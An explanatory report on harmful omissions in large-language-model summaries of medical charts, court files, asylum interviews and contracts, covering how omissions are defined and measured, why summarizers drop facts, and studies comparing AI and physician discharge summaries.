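# Harmful omissions in AI summaries of clinical and legal records

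## What counts as a harmful omission

Hospitals, courts, government departments and law firms now use large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to summarize long records. A doctor reads a paragraph instead of years of clinic notes, and an asylum official reads a short digest of a fifty-page interview. Several recent evaluations have found more content missing from these summaries than invented, although invented content, usually called hallucination, is their best-known fault.

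An omission is information in the source record (the chart, consultation, court file, interview or contract that the model condenses) that the summary should contain but does not. Every summary leaves things out, and what it should contain depends on what a particular reader needs it for, so nobody can count omissions without first settling that need.

### The records and their readers

Medicine has two main kinds of tool. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then checks and signs. A chart summary tool summarizes documents already in the patient's record. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) studied a chart summary tool that Epic Systems, an American vendor of health-record software, builds into its product and is now extending nationwide. In the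 version they tested in 2024, the physician picked notes from a list and OpenAI's GPT-4 condensed them using a fixed prompt that was the same for emergency doctors and family doctors. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) lists Stanford's ChatEHR and Penn Medicine's Chart Hero as tools of the same kind.

An omission from a scribe's note is more lasting than one from a chart summary, because the note becomes the record and later readers will usually see nothing else. A reader with doubts about a chart summary can still go back to the underlying notes.

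Court files are even longer. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested models on American civil rights lawsuits, where one case can run to dozens of filings. One example has 14 documents, together about as long as five novels. Legal experts write summaries of such cases for a public database, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and spend one to four hours on each. Judges might also read AI summaries. California judges are trying out an AI assistant (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026, *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial*). The Canadian Judicial Council issued updated guidelines on AI in the courts in October 2026 (Salyzyn, 2026, *Summarize This?*).

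The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarises asylum interviews for officials deciding claims. The tool's designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple. Officials must still read all the evidence, according to a ministerial answer of April 2026 in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026).

Lawyers and managers use contract summaries to find out what a party has agreed to. The word "omission" can be confusing here because it has a second meaning. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), which tests how well models review contracts, uses it for a term or disclosure missing from the contract itself. A contract can have this defect even when its summary is complete.

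### Omission, fabrication, error and compression

A fabrication is a statement in the summary that the source record does not support. EHRIntelligence relays an example in which a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the model's summary added "fever", which could make a doctor more likely to diagnose pneumonia. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found summaries with follow-up appointments in rheumatology and neurology that were not in the original note.

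An error, in the narrower sense, is something the source covers but the summary gets wrong. Reviewers in the same study found a bedside examination reported as positive when it had been negative. One of Kahl's physicians noticed that a summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "moderate" when the cardiology note graded it "severe". Researchers often count errors and fabrications together, as Kahl and colleagues did with the heart valve, because both add incorrect information to the summary.

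An omission differs from a false statement because every sentence in the summary may still be true. Another of Kahl's physicians remarked that a patient was having tests for a kidney transplant. One of the summarized notes listed the tests, but the summary left them out. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark for AI in judicial work, makes the same distinction for law, where an output with no false content can still be legally incomplete and so may mislead.

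Harmful omissions are hard to distinguish from ordinary compression because the text looks the same in both cases, and whether a missing detail matters depends on what the reader needs to know. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated consultation in which a 49-year-old woman complains of fatigue and dizziness. The AI summary left out that she had eaten two cheeseburgers on a trip, that the trip was to Vermont, and that her hemoglobin was low. The low hemoglobin could explain the fatigue, so leaving it out is a clear fault. The trip to Vermont can probably be left out unless the doctor suspects Lyme disease, in which case it may be critical.

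So the standard has to come from the task. *TriBench-Ko* requires summaries of court judgments to keep the statutes and precedents the court applied, its findings of fact, and the reasoning that led to its decision. Medicine has no single list of what a summary must keep. Emergency and primary care physicians want different information from the same chart, and Kahl and colleagues suspect that using one fixed prompt caused some of the omissions their physicians reported.

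Even readers with the same job disagree about which omissions matter. Lin and colleagues asked two board-certified clinicians to review 250 sentences that their software had flagged as missing from AI-written accounts of hospital stays. At least one clinician called 141 of them meaningful omissions, but both did so for only 71.

A note's score can also depend heavily on which list of required facts is used. Fox, Markham and colleagues built a test of omission detection at Composo, a company that sells evaluation software, and described it in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The lists that people wrote for the test's invented consultations averaged about 24 facts. Lists that a language model extracted from transcripts averaged about 42 before the team trimmed them to the core facts. A note containing exactly the 24 facts on a human list would be complete by that list but under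 60% complete by a list of 42. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a concise note can legitimately leave out things the consultation established.

### Four forms of omission

The examples in this table are invented.

| What is lost | Source record | Summary | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole fact | "Takes ramipril. Allergic to penicillin." | "Takes ramipril." | A doctor prescribes amoxicillin, a penicillin |
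| A qualifier | "Suspected epilepsy, awaiting tests" | "Epilepsy" | The patient starts long-term medication for a condition nobody has confirmed |
| An exception | "Liability is limited to $1 million, except for fraud" | "Liability is limited to $1 million" | A defrauded client settles for far too little |
| A negative finding | "Headache, no neck stiffness, no rash" | "Headache" | The next doctor cannot tell whether anyone looked for signs of meningitis |

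A qualifier is any condition, exception, degree of uncertainty or limit attached to a statement. Exceptions have their own row because they tend to appear far from the statements they modify. A contract may cap liability in one clause and lift the cap for fraud several pages later, so a summary can reproduce the first clause accurately and still mislead readers by omitting the second.

A lost qualifier can be both an omission and an error. When a summary drops the word "suspected", it leaves out information and also makes a false statement about the patient. Researchers classify such cases differently. Schumacher and colleagues count "severe pain" reduced to "pain" as an omission. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) does the same when "antibiotic given" replaces a drug's name, dose and timing. Fox and colleagues use a separate category for uncertain statements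 that become definite, such as when a doctor thinks the patient has a little contusion and the note records it as a definite diagnosis. Two studies can therefore report different omission rates for the same summaries.

That last example came from a note written by a clinician. Fox and colleagues used a model to compare 53 clinician-written notes with their transcripts. It listed 1,030 discrepancies, large and small, of which 574 were missing facts and 107 were uncertain statements written as more certain. The notes were terse by design, which inflates the count of missing facts, but people clearly lose qualifiers too.

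Some negative findings justify a decision, even though they look expendable because they record things that did not happen. Doctors call these pertinent negatives. For example, a doctor may treat chest pain as a muscle strain largely because the patient denied having heart symptoms. If the note leaves out those denials, a reader cannot tell whether the doctor asked about the symptoms.

### Recall, severity and the dangerous 95%

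Measuring omissions requires judging the salience and coverage of each fact in the source. Salience is how much the fact deserves a place in the summary, which Lin and colleagues measure as the probability that a clinician would include it, given the whole record. Coverage is whether the summary conveys the fact in any wording. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines omissions as source sentences with importance 1 and coverage 0, so leaving out an unimportant sentence does not count as an omission.

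Recall is the share of required facts that appear in the summary, and precision is the share of facts in the summary that are correct. Omissions lower recall, while fabrications and errors lower precision. Dou and colleagues compute both from a checklist of 26 kinds of information that a lawsuit summary should contain where they apply, such as the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought.

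Suppose a patient's chart holds 20 facts that a summary should include, and two summaries each leave out at least one but state nothing false. Summary A omits four minor facts: the patient's occupation, the month of a flu vaccination, an old ankle sprain and the name of a referring clinic. Summary B omits only the fact that the patient once had anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, after taking penicillin.

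Only Summary B omits a fact whose absence could kill the patient, yet it scores at least as well as Summary A on recall, precision and F1, the usual way of combining the two. B includes 19 of the 20 facts, a recall of 95%, while A includes 16, a recall of 80%. Both have a precision of 100%, so F1 is 0.97 for B and 0.89 for A.

Recall gives each fact the same weight. Facts can instead be weighted by severity, a rating of how much harm omitting them could do, and researchers have written rubrics for assigning these ratings. Schumacher and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 point for omitting a critical fact, 0.5 for an important one and 0.1 for any other. On those weights alone, A's penalty is 0.4 and B's is 1.0, which correctly ranks B as worse. But a summary that omitted eleven minor facts would score 1.1, worse than the one that omitted the anaphylaxis. In any total, enough minor omissions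 can outweigh a lethal one, so a sensible evaluation also reports critical omissions separately.

An omission is consequential if it could change what a competent reader decides or does. Most omissions that reviewers count do not meet this standard. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors compared 450 AI-drafted notes with transcripts of the consultations. They marked 1,712 transcript sentences as wrongly left out and classed 286 of them, about one in six, as major, meaning the omission could alter diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. TechTarget reported on a study in which physicians noted omissions in 25% of AI-written discharge summaries but rated 88% of all the summaries as having no potential for harm.

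Both sets of ratings are predictions of harm by people reading documents. An omission causes harm only if a reader relies on the summary and acts differently because of the gap, and someone is worse off as a result. Neither study could observe whether this happened.

### Why a missing fact is hard to check

Checking a summary for fabrication is tedious but well defined. The reader looks in the source for support for each sentence of the summary. To check for omissions, the reader has to go through the source, decide which facts matter, and look for each of them in the summary. This takes up most of the time the summary was meant to save. In one collection of hospital discharge records that Bedi and colleagues used, the source averaged 358 sentences, ten times the length of the summary.

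Lin and colleagues explain that omissions are harder to check for than fabrications because a fabrication is a claim someone can verify, while for omissions there is no fixed set of claims to start from. A reader who finds "fever" in a summary can search the X-ray report for it, but a reader of Summary B has no reason to search for penicillin.

Some of the four forms of omission are harder to detect than others. When a summary drops a qualifier, it still contains the statement that was qualified, so anyone who looks up "epilepsy" in the chart will find "suspected" beside it. A missing exception is about as easy to catch if it is in the same sentence as the rule, but much harder if it is ten pages away. When a summary omits a whole fact or a negative finding, it can leave the reader with nothing to look up.

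A missing detail is also ambiguous. If a summary doesn't mention allergies, the patient may have none, the doctor may not have asked, or the model may have left out the answer. Some of the prompts that Asgari and colleagues tested instruct the model always to record whether the patient has drug allergies. If the model then misses an allergy, the error tends to appear as a false statement, "no known allergies", which a reader can check against the source. This method works only for facts that somebody thought to list in advance, so it would not cover a detail such as a trip to Vermont.

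## Why summarizers drop what matters

A fact can disappear at five points between the source record and the reader: when software chooses which documents to send to the model, when the model reads them, when it selects facts for the summary, when it rewords them, and when someone later uses the summary as source material for another one. The patient in Summary B once had anaphylaxis after penicillin. If only an emergency note from 2014 mentions it, the software may never send that note. If it does, the model may miss one line in a long file, or leave it out because summaries for a knee clinic rarely mention penicillin. The model may also reword it as "penicillin intolerance", which could mean an upset stomach.

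The evidence for the five steps is uneven. Vendors and hospitals disclose their tools' input limits. Experiments have shown losses in reading, selection and rewording, though many used question-answering tests or scientific papers instead of summaries of patient or court records. Explanations of why models select the facts they do are mostly inferences, as is the claim that one summary's omissions carry over into the next.

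### What the model receives

Epic's chart summary tool, as UCLA set it up for a trial in 2026, accepts at most 24,000 characters or 30 notes, according to the trial registration reproduced by Syfrah (2026). Clinicians can choose the notes, and otherwise the system picks recent ones. The character limit is the tighter of the two, because four progress notes of average length nearly fill it. The rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany put that average at 5,961 characters in slides published with Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk at a National Academies workshop in April 2026.

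Some software truncates a record, meaning it cuts the record to fit a limit. If it keeps the newest notes, it drops the oldest facts first, and it drops them soonest for patients with frequent appointments. The version that Kahl and colleagues tested in 2024 had a limit of 8,192 tokens (word fragments used to measure text length) for the notes and summary combined. Physicians in the study mentioned this limit 27 times in their comments, and one got a summary of only two notes. Kahl and colleagues note that newer models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, though longer inputs cost more and take longer to process. The UCLA trial won't show how much the current limit matters to patients, because its primary aim is to measure physicians' own ratings of their workload, according to UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*.

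Other tools limit what they read by date or type of document. In *From Notes to Knowledge*, Akron Children's describes an outpatient tool that covers the past three years. Stanford tested another tool, MedAgentBrief, for drafting discharge summaries. According to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, it writes its first draft from the admission note and the last progress note, then works through the remaining progress notes one by one. That process doesn't include laboratory and pathology results stored elsewhere. The items physicians found missing included these results and events that happened after the tool produced its overnight draft, according to epocrates.

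Some systems search the record instead of truncating it. This method, called retrieval, splits the record into pieces and sends the model only those that best match a query. *ClinTraceBench* (Wang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) tested retrieval on 385 artificial doctor-patient dialogues that a model had generated from real hospital data. The top-ranked visit contained the answer to a question 59.5% of the time, and at least one of the top five did 92.6% of the time. Even with five visits retrieved, the model did not receive the answer to about one question in fourteen.

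Those were specific questions, such as the value of a named test on a given date. Nothing in a request to "summarize this patient" resembles a note about a penicillin reaction, so retrieval is probably worse at finding facts nobody has asked about.

### Reading a long record

Early language models used the beginning and end of a long input better than the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Summaries show the same effect. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) found that summaries were less faithful to documents in the middle of the input. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) checked where in the source models had found their evidence. Every model tested without extra training underused the middle, while the reference summaries drew evenly on the whole document in all but one collection. The order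 of documents can also affect whose account gets into a summary. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes earlier work in which tweets were sorted by dialect and the summaries could favor whichever group came first.

It is less clear how much this matters for patient records. Basu (2026), in *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, took questions that clinicians had asked about real records and noted where in each patient's timeline the answer lay. Accuracy was 59.5% for answers in the tenth of the timeline where the models did best and 37.6% in the tenth where they did worst. But the worst tenth was well past the middle, and accuracy for answers in the middle of the record was on average only 2.0 points lower than for the rest. The questions also differed between positions, so some of the difference in accuracy may come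 from harder questions. The models were also old, mostly versions of GPT-4 and small open models.

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test by moving the same document to five positions among twenty. GPT-5.2's scores in English differed by 2.1 points between the best and worst positions, which could be due to chance with only 500 questions at each position. The smallest model they tested had a gap of 6.8 points, and models that reason at length before answering gave more even results. But in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of 82 out of 95 models on clinical text tasks, and weaker models lost the most.

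Where a fact sits in a record now looks like a smaller problem than how long the record is and how scattered the relevant facts are. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in 976 real pregnancies. Each model answered once with only the relevant facts and once with the patient's whole record up to the decision. Every model did worse with the whole record, by 8 to 23 points. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of them, fell from 79.1% to 68.7%. The records averaged about 31,000 tokens, well within what these models accept, so truncation can't explain most of the loss.

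Accuracy fell further as records got longer. Dou and colleagues saw a similar decline with longer court cases. Accuracy also tended to be lowest when the evidence was spread over the pregnancy. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 63.0% on questions that depended on one explicit finding and 52.3% on questions that required combining findings from different dates.

Xiang and colleagues also gave the models only the records from the day of the decision. Fourteen of the 17 did better with the full history, but by less than 7 points. Raising the input limits of chart tools should therefore help, but models will still overlook some of the text that truncation used to remove.

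Summarizers are probably especially likely to drop facts that appear only once. Doctors copy medication lists from note to note, so a record may contain "takes ramipril" thirty times and the penicillin reaction once. This is an inference, because none of these experiments varied how often a fact appeared.

### Choosing what to include

The physicians in Kahl's study often found that a fact missing from a summary was in one of the source notes. One summary left out a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe mood condition, even though her doctors had changed her medication for it. Another, for a patient having a colonoscopy, included her bunions and chicken pox.

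Wang and colleagues directly tested what information a summary keeps. In some dialogues, they inserted a sentence in which the doctor linked a finding to a diagnosis. They then had DeepSeek-V3 write a summary of up to 500 tokens, and four models answered questions from the summary alone. In the 19 cases where the dialogue had included the sentence, none of the four could recover the link. The laboratory result usually stayed in the summary, but the doctor's statement of what it meant did not. The test was small and used artificial dialogues, but it rules out input limits as the cause because the summarizer received the sentence in all 19 cases.

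The same experiment shows how much detail a general-purpose summary loses. When asked for a single test result from a particular date, the four models were right 78% to 84% of the time with the full dialogue and 35% or 36% of the time with the summary. Most of that loss is ordinary compression. The models scored about 90% when given a table of each visit's data instead of the summary. Doubling the summary's length did not remove its disadvantage on questions about trends and comparisons, so lack of space was not the only problem.

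The usual explanation is that models learn what matters from the summaries they have seen. Lin and colleagues show that this is possible with a detector that learns from summaries clinicians wrote in the past. But past summaries mostly show what matters in a typical case. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training summaries list the patient's current drugs and three mention a relative who nearly died under anesthesia. A model could in principle learn to include this family history whenever it appears in the chart, but it has only three examples to learn from, and the history may determine which anesthetic is safe.

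This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* found that models did poorly at capturing patients' values and personal circumstances, and suggests that biomedical content dominates their training data. It did not test this explanation by changing the training data. Physicians' reports don't settle the matter either. Among the causes of omissions in the Stanford pilot, epocrates lists details the model "didn't recognize as important," but this doesn't explain why the model missed their importance.

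Instructions to be brief make omissions more likely, because including one fact means leaving out another. Training on human preferences may have the same effect if the people rating summaries prefer short, fluent text and don't check it against the source.

### Rewording

Facts that make it into the summary can still lose their qualifiers. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) is the most detailed study of this, though it covers scientific papers, not patient or legal records. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts from science and medical journals and 600 of full medical articles, and checked whether each stated the conclusions more broadly than the original did.

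They counted three kinds of broadening. A summary could turn a finding about particular participants into a claim about a whole category of people, put a past-tense result into the present tense, or turn a description into a recommendation. In one example, the original concluded that dulaglutide, taken once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the doses, the comparison and the time limit, and added a claim about safety that was not in the original conclusion.

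Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts. Broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B than in the originals, depending on the model and prompt. The three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with experts' summaries of the full articles, written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', so a tendency common to all summarizers does not fully explain the models' results.

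Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved with that instruction. Making text generation less random also helped.

These results need some care because Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of these models in March 2025, and some of the changes they counted are mild, such as "was associated" becoming "is associated". In a patient's chart, though, a change of tense can matter a great deal, since "took warfarin" and "takes warfarin" call for different decisions before surgery.

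There is less evidence from material closer to clinical practice. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that condensed transcripts of Japanese medical videos tended to lose conversational hedges and keep more of the formal ones. Patients and doctors talk in conversational hedges, so summaries of consultations may be especially likely to lose them. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* gives a hypothetical case in which a patient's "I think this is anxiety" becomes "Symptoms caused by anxiety."

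Yazdany's slides show two treatment plans for lupus, one from before she had an AI scribe and one from after. In the first, she suggests trying a higher dose of an immune-suppressing drug and going back down if stomach symptoms return. The second just lists the drugs to increase, decrease or continue. The two plans don't appear to come from the same visit, so they illustrate the problem but can't be used to measure it. Yazdany doesn't use the scribe for this part of the note because she thinks the case through by writing it.

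### When a summary becomes a source

At the time of the UCLA trial, Epic's tool did not store its summaries in the patient's chart, so later tools would not normally read them. Scribe notes and discharge summaries do stay in the chart. Lee, an emergency physician, describes a scribe leaving out a symptom and a busy doctor signing the note in five seconds. The omission is then in the legal record and "in every system downstream". Lee bases this argument on how the systems connect and offers no measurements.

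The test by Wang and colleagues supports part of this. When the summary had lost the link between finding and diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered it no more often than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. A better model working from a summary can't restore missing information unless it can also consult the original.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, come closest to testing reuse in real hospital records. They took 300 admissions, inserted AI-written summaries among the original notes, and had other models write an account of each hospital stay. When AI summaries made up half the record, another model rated these accounts 0.47 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale than when the added text was copied from human notes. The effect was modest, about half the variation between repeated runs. The accounts did not get worse when a model rephrased the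 copied notes but kept their content, which suggests that the decline came from the summaries' content rather than their style.

Liu and colleagues also inserted possible diagnoses that the records did not support. Their main model repeated 16% to 25% of these, almost always as possibilities, and the usual quality scores did not reflect the change.

Both experiments added text to the record, so they show that a later model can pick up an earlier model's errors, but not that omissions carry over. The later model also had access to the original notes, whereas a scribe's note may be the only record of a consultation.

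## Omissions in summaries of hospital and care records

By February 2026, Epic's chart summary feature was running more than 16 million times a month, about three times as often as in November, according to Healthcare Dive figures cited in The State of AI. Clinicians also summarize records with hospitals' own tools. Stanford opened ChatEHR, a chat window inside the patient record, to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that summaries were the most common request, at 30% of queries. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that 1,028 people used over five months at a European university hospital. Summarizing was one of the main tasks in its pilot.

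Studies of what such summaries omit are very small by comparison. Most cover between 100 and 300 summaries, and they count omissions differently, so nobody can rank the tools by comparing the studies' omission percentages.

### Summaries of a single emergency note

Williams, Bains and colleagues took 100 random visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, gave GPT-4 the clinician's note from each, and asked for a discharge summary. Two emergency physicians in training compared each summary with the note. They found relevant information missing from 47 summaries, fabrications in 42, and no faults in 33.

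The notes were too short for input length to explain these omissions. Their median length was about 800 words, and the median GPT-4 summary was 235 words. The brevity of the summaries doesn't fully explain the omissions either, because the older GPT-3.5 wrote longer summaries, with a median of 370 words, and still left relevant information out of 50 of them.

The way the researchers prepared the notes inflated this study's count of fabrications, which was almost as high as its count of omissions. According to the first version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries* (2024), GPT-4 invented text 15 times to fill gaps where software had removed identifying details. Another 21 fabrications were follow-up appointments, follow-up instructions or advice on when to come back. These often suited the patient, but an invented appointment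 can still leave someone waiting for a visit that nobody has booked. When the team excluded both groups, the share of faultless summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

### How much doctors leave out

The results above do not show whether a doctor would have done better. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) compared physicians with GPT-4 Turbo on 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the same university. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of each discharge summary from all the earlier notes, and the physician's version was already on file. Two hospitalists (doctors who look after hospital inpatients) checked both versions against the notes without knowing which was which. The table gives the totals for each set of 100 summaries.

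| Type of fault | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 175 | 86 |
| Inaccuracies | 93 | 65 |
| Fabrications | 23 | 31 |
| Faults of any type that could cause permanent harm | 6, of which 5 omissions | 5, all omissions |

The model left out twice as much as the physicians, but the small difference in fabrications could be due to chance. Ten of the 11 faults that reviewers thought could cause permanent harm were omissions. The reviewers rated a typical fault as equally harmful whether the model or a physician had made it, but they rated the model's summaries as riskier overall, probably because they contained more faults. Both average risk ratings were low, at 0.84 for the model's summaries and 0.36 for the physicians' on a scale from 0 to 7, where 1 means possible distress or inconvenience.

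Even so, reviewers gave the two sets about the same marks for overall quality and had no clear preference. They found the model's summaries less comprehensive but more concise and coherent. A hospital that looked only at overall quality would have missed that the model's summaries had twice as many omissions.

The same trade-off appeared in a Dutch hospital. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, tested Epic's GPT-4o discharge tool on 292 patients who went home during one week in April 2025. Clinicians who didn't know who or what had written each summary rated the model's as less complete but more concise than the physicians', with equal total scores. Both reviewers would have trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%.

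Mehri and colleagues also found that the physicians' summaries ranged from 40 to 966 words, while the model's ranged only from 68 to 176. The model's summaries of complicated stays were therefore not much longer than its summaries of simple ones, and they probably omitted more information as a result.

The reviewers in this study saw the two summaries but not the patient's record. They could notice a fact that appeared in only one summary, but not a fact missing from both, so the 20 summaries they marked as seriously incomplete are a minimum. Their finding of no fabrications is also weak evidence, because they could not check plausible statements against the record.

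In a larger comparison at five London hospital sites, Goldsmith and colleagues had physicians check 649 discharge summaries by clinicians and 645 by GPT-4o mini against the full records. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 26.2% of the model's summaries scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect data, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians'. For requested actions and plans after discharge, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%. These scores combine missing and incorrect data, but the model's summaries also rated better for completeness, which was scored separately.

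Some smaller studies also report results more favorable to the models. In a pilot at NYU Langone in New York, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, senior physicians judged the model's drafts at least as complete as their colleagues'. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated primary care records. Raters scored the AI summary higher overall in 25 of 70 cases, and in those cases they tended to find that it had kept the important information.

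The London team designed its prompt with clinicians, which may have helped the model. The London clinicians may also have had less time to write than the San Francisco hospitalists. The results can't separate these explanations, but they show that the human baseline varies a lot, so a model may omit more than a careful hospitalist but less than an overworked junior doctor.

### Reports from people using the tools

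Kahl and colleagues let six emergency physicians and four primary care physicians try Epic's chart summary tool on recent patient records before their hospitals switched it on. The physicians produced 208 summaries and commented on 147 of them. Two reviewers sorted the comments by topic and found 46 about missing information, 5 about fabrications or other incorrect statements, and 71 that were positive.

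These numbers include only what physicians chose to mention. A physician who wrote "great summary" may not have checked the notes for gaps, so 46 could be far too low. The vendor's feedback form recorded even less. It asked for a positive or negative rating, and some physicians rated a summary positive and then described its faults in a comment.

MedAgentBrief, Stanford's tool for drafting discharge summaries, had a more realistic test from August to October 2025, when it wrote a new draft every night for each patient on a 24-bed unit. The unit's 11 hospitalists could use or ignore the drafts. François Grolleau and colleagues followed 384 discharges, and the physicians used the draft in 219 of them. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports a 25% omission rate from this pilot, based on physicians' detailed feedback on 100 drafts. The physicians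 also found inaccuracies in 20 drafts and fabrications in two.

Those 100 drafts weren't a random sample. The physicians reviewed 88 of the 219 drafts they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't. If they tended to reject the worst drafts without giving a reason, the true omission rate is higher than 25%.

Routine use produces even less feedback of this kind. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users rate its answers. *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice* describes another Stanford pilot, in which 26 clinicians generated 783 summaries and commented on 124. Yuksel saw feedback decline once the European hospital's assistant moved from the pilot to everyday use, and recommends adding automated monitoring.

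Stanford already monitors ChatEHR summaries automatically, but for unsupported claims rather than omissions. The software breaks each summary into single claims and checks whether the patient's record supports them. In a sample of 719 summaries, Shah and colleagues found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 were fabrications and 1.60 contradicted the record. A summary that left out a patient's penicillin reaction would pass this check if the record supported the claims it did include. Source links don't reveal omissions either. Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, describe a record search tool that cites a source for every claim in its answers, which helps readers check those claims but not find what was left out.

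### Which facts go missing

In the emergency department study, GPT-4 most often left out findings from the physical examination. Reviewers counted 13 omissions of abnormal findings, including a cut on the patient's left side and a heart murmur. They also counted eight missing imaging results, seven missing symptoms or concerns, and seven missing details of treatment in the department, mostly specialist consultations. One summary omitted doctors' concern about a Tylenol overdose, which is dangerous because the liver damage from such an overdose can take days to appear.

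The Dutch summaries had different gaps. Among the 20 that reviewers marked as seriously incomplete, ten left out part of what happened during the hospital stay, nine lacked part of the management plan and seven lacked diagnostic tests. Medication details were missing from five and follow-up advice from two. The physical examination, the most common gap in the San Francisco summaries, was missing from only one. The difference may reflect the type of document, since an emergency summary covers one visit, in which the examination is often the main evidence, while a summary of a hospital stay has to explain a sequence of events.

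At Stanford, the physicians' comments fell into three groups. Some drafts left out the plan for a long-term condition that had hardly changed. Others lost a qualifier, giving a diagnosis without conveying that the doctors were unsure of it or were considering alternatives. The rest mentioned the detail but gave it too little emphasis. Many researchers would not count that last group as omissions, so Stanford's 25% may include some faults that other studies would ignore.

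These categories are too broad to answer some of the most important safety questions. A count of omissions under "medication" doesn't show whether a summary left out a vitamin or a halved dose of a blood thinner. The published breakdowns also give no figure for tests still pending at discharge, which the next doctor needs to know about to look for the results. The emergency department reviewers did check allergies and contraindications separately, and these were not among the two sections with the most omissions.

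Models may also leave out more for some patients than for others. When Epic's tool omitted a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, the physician asked whether the model was biased against considering women's symptoms. Kahl and colleagues recorded this as a possible case of sex bias, but one summary isn't enough to tell, since the same tool also dropped facts unrelated to sex. A proper test would compare what the model omits from summaries of two records that differ only in the patient's sex. Mehri and colleagues suggest testing the effects of age and sex as a next step for discharge summaries.

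### From omission to harm

Reviewers mostly predicted little harm. In the published version of the emergency department study, they gave the faults an average harm score of 0.57 out of 7, and only three faults reached 4, the level for possible permanent harm. At Stanford, physicians saw some potential for harm in 12 of the 100 drafts and thought nine of those unlikely to cause even mild harm.

The most serious rating in the Stanford pilot shows how uncertain predictions of harm are. According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), the draft correctly noted that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral drug to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A reader could easily conclude that the original infection still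 needed treatment. The physician rated the draft as likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers later decided that it posed no risk.

The Stanford raters had also looked after the patients themselves, which most readers of a discharge summary have not. Grolleau and colleagues note that physicians could identify the omissions during review and that none changed immediate decisions. This is reassuring about drafts that a hospitalist checks before signing, but less so about summaries read by a family doctor who meets the patient two weeks later and has nothing else to go on.

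Indirect evidence suggests that missing information can hurt patients. Williams, Bains and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients with no discharge summary had a 79% higher rate of readmission within seven days. But those patients may have differed from the others in other ways, and the effect of lacking a whole summary is a poor guide to the effect of omitting one fact from it.

Summaries can also prevent omissions by including facts a busy doctor would have missed. April Liang, a Stanford hospitalist who worked on the MedAgentBrief study, recalled a draft that highlighted a patient's anemia, which was not central to the hospital stay but mattered to the primary care team. In another case, a ChatEHR user was trying to identify a cancer from a lymph node sample after almost 70 laboratory stains had not settled the diagnosis. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another hospital,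 which led to a definite answer. These are anecdotes, but any estimate of harm to patients has to weigh such cases against the omissions.

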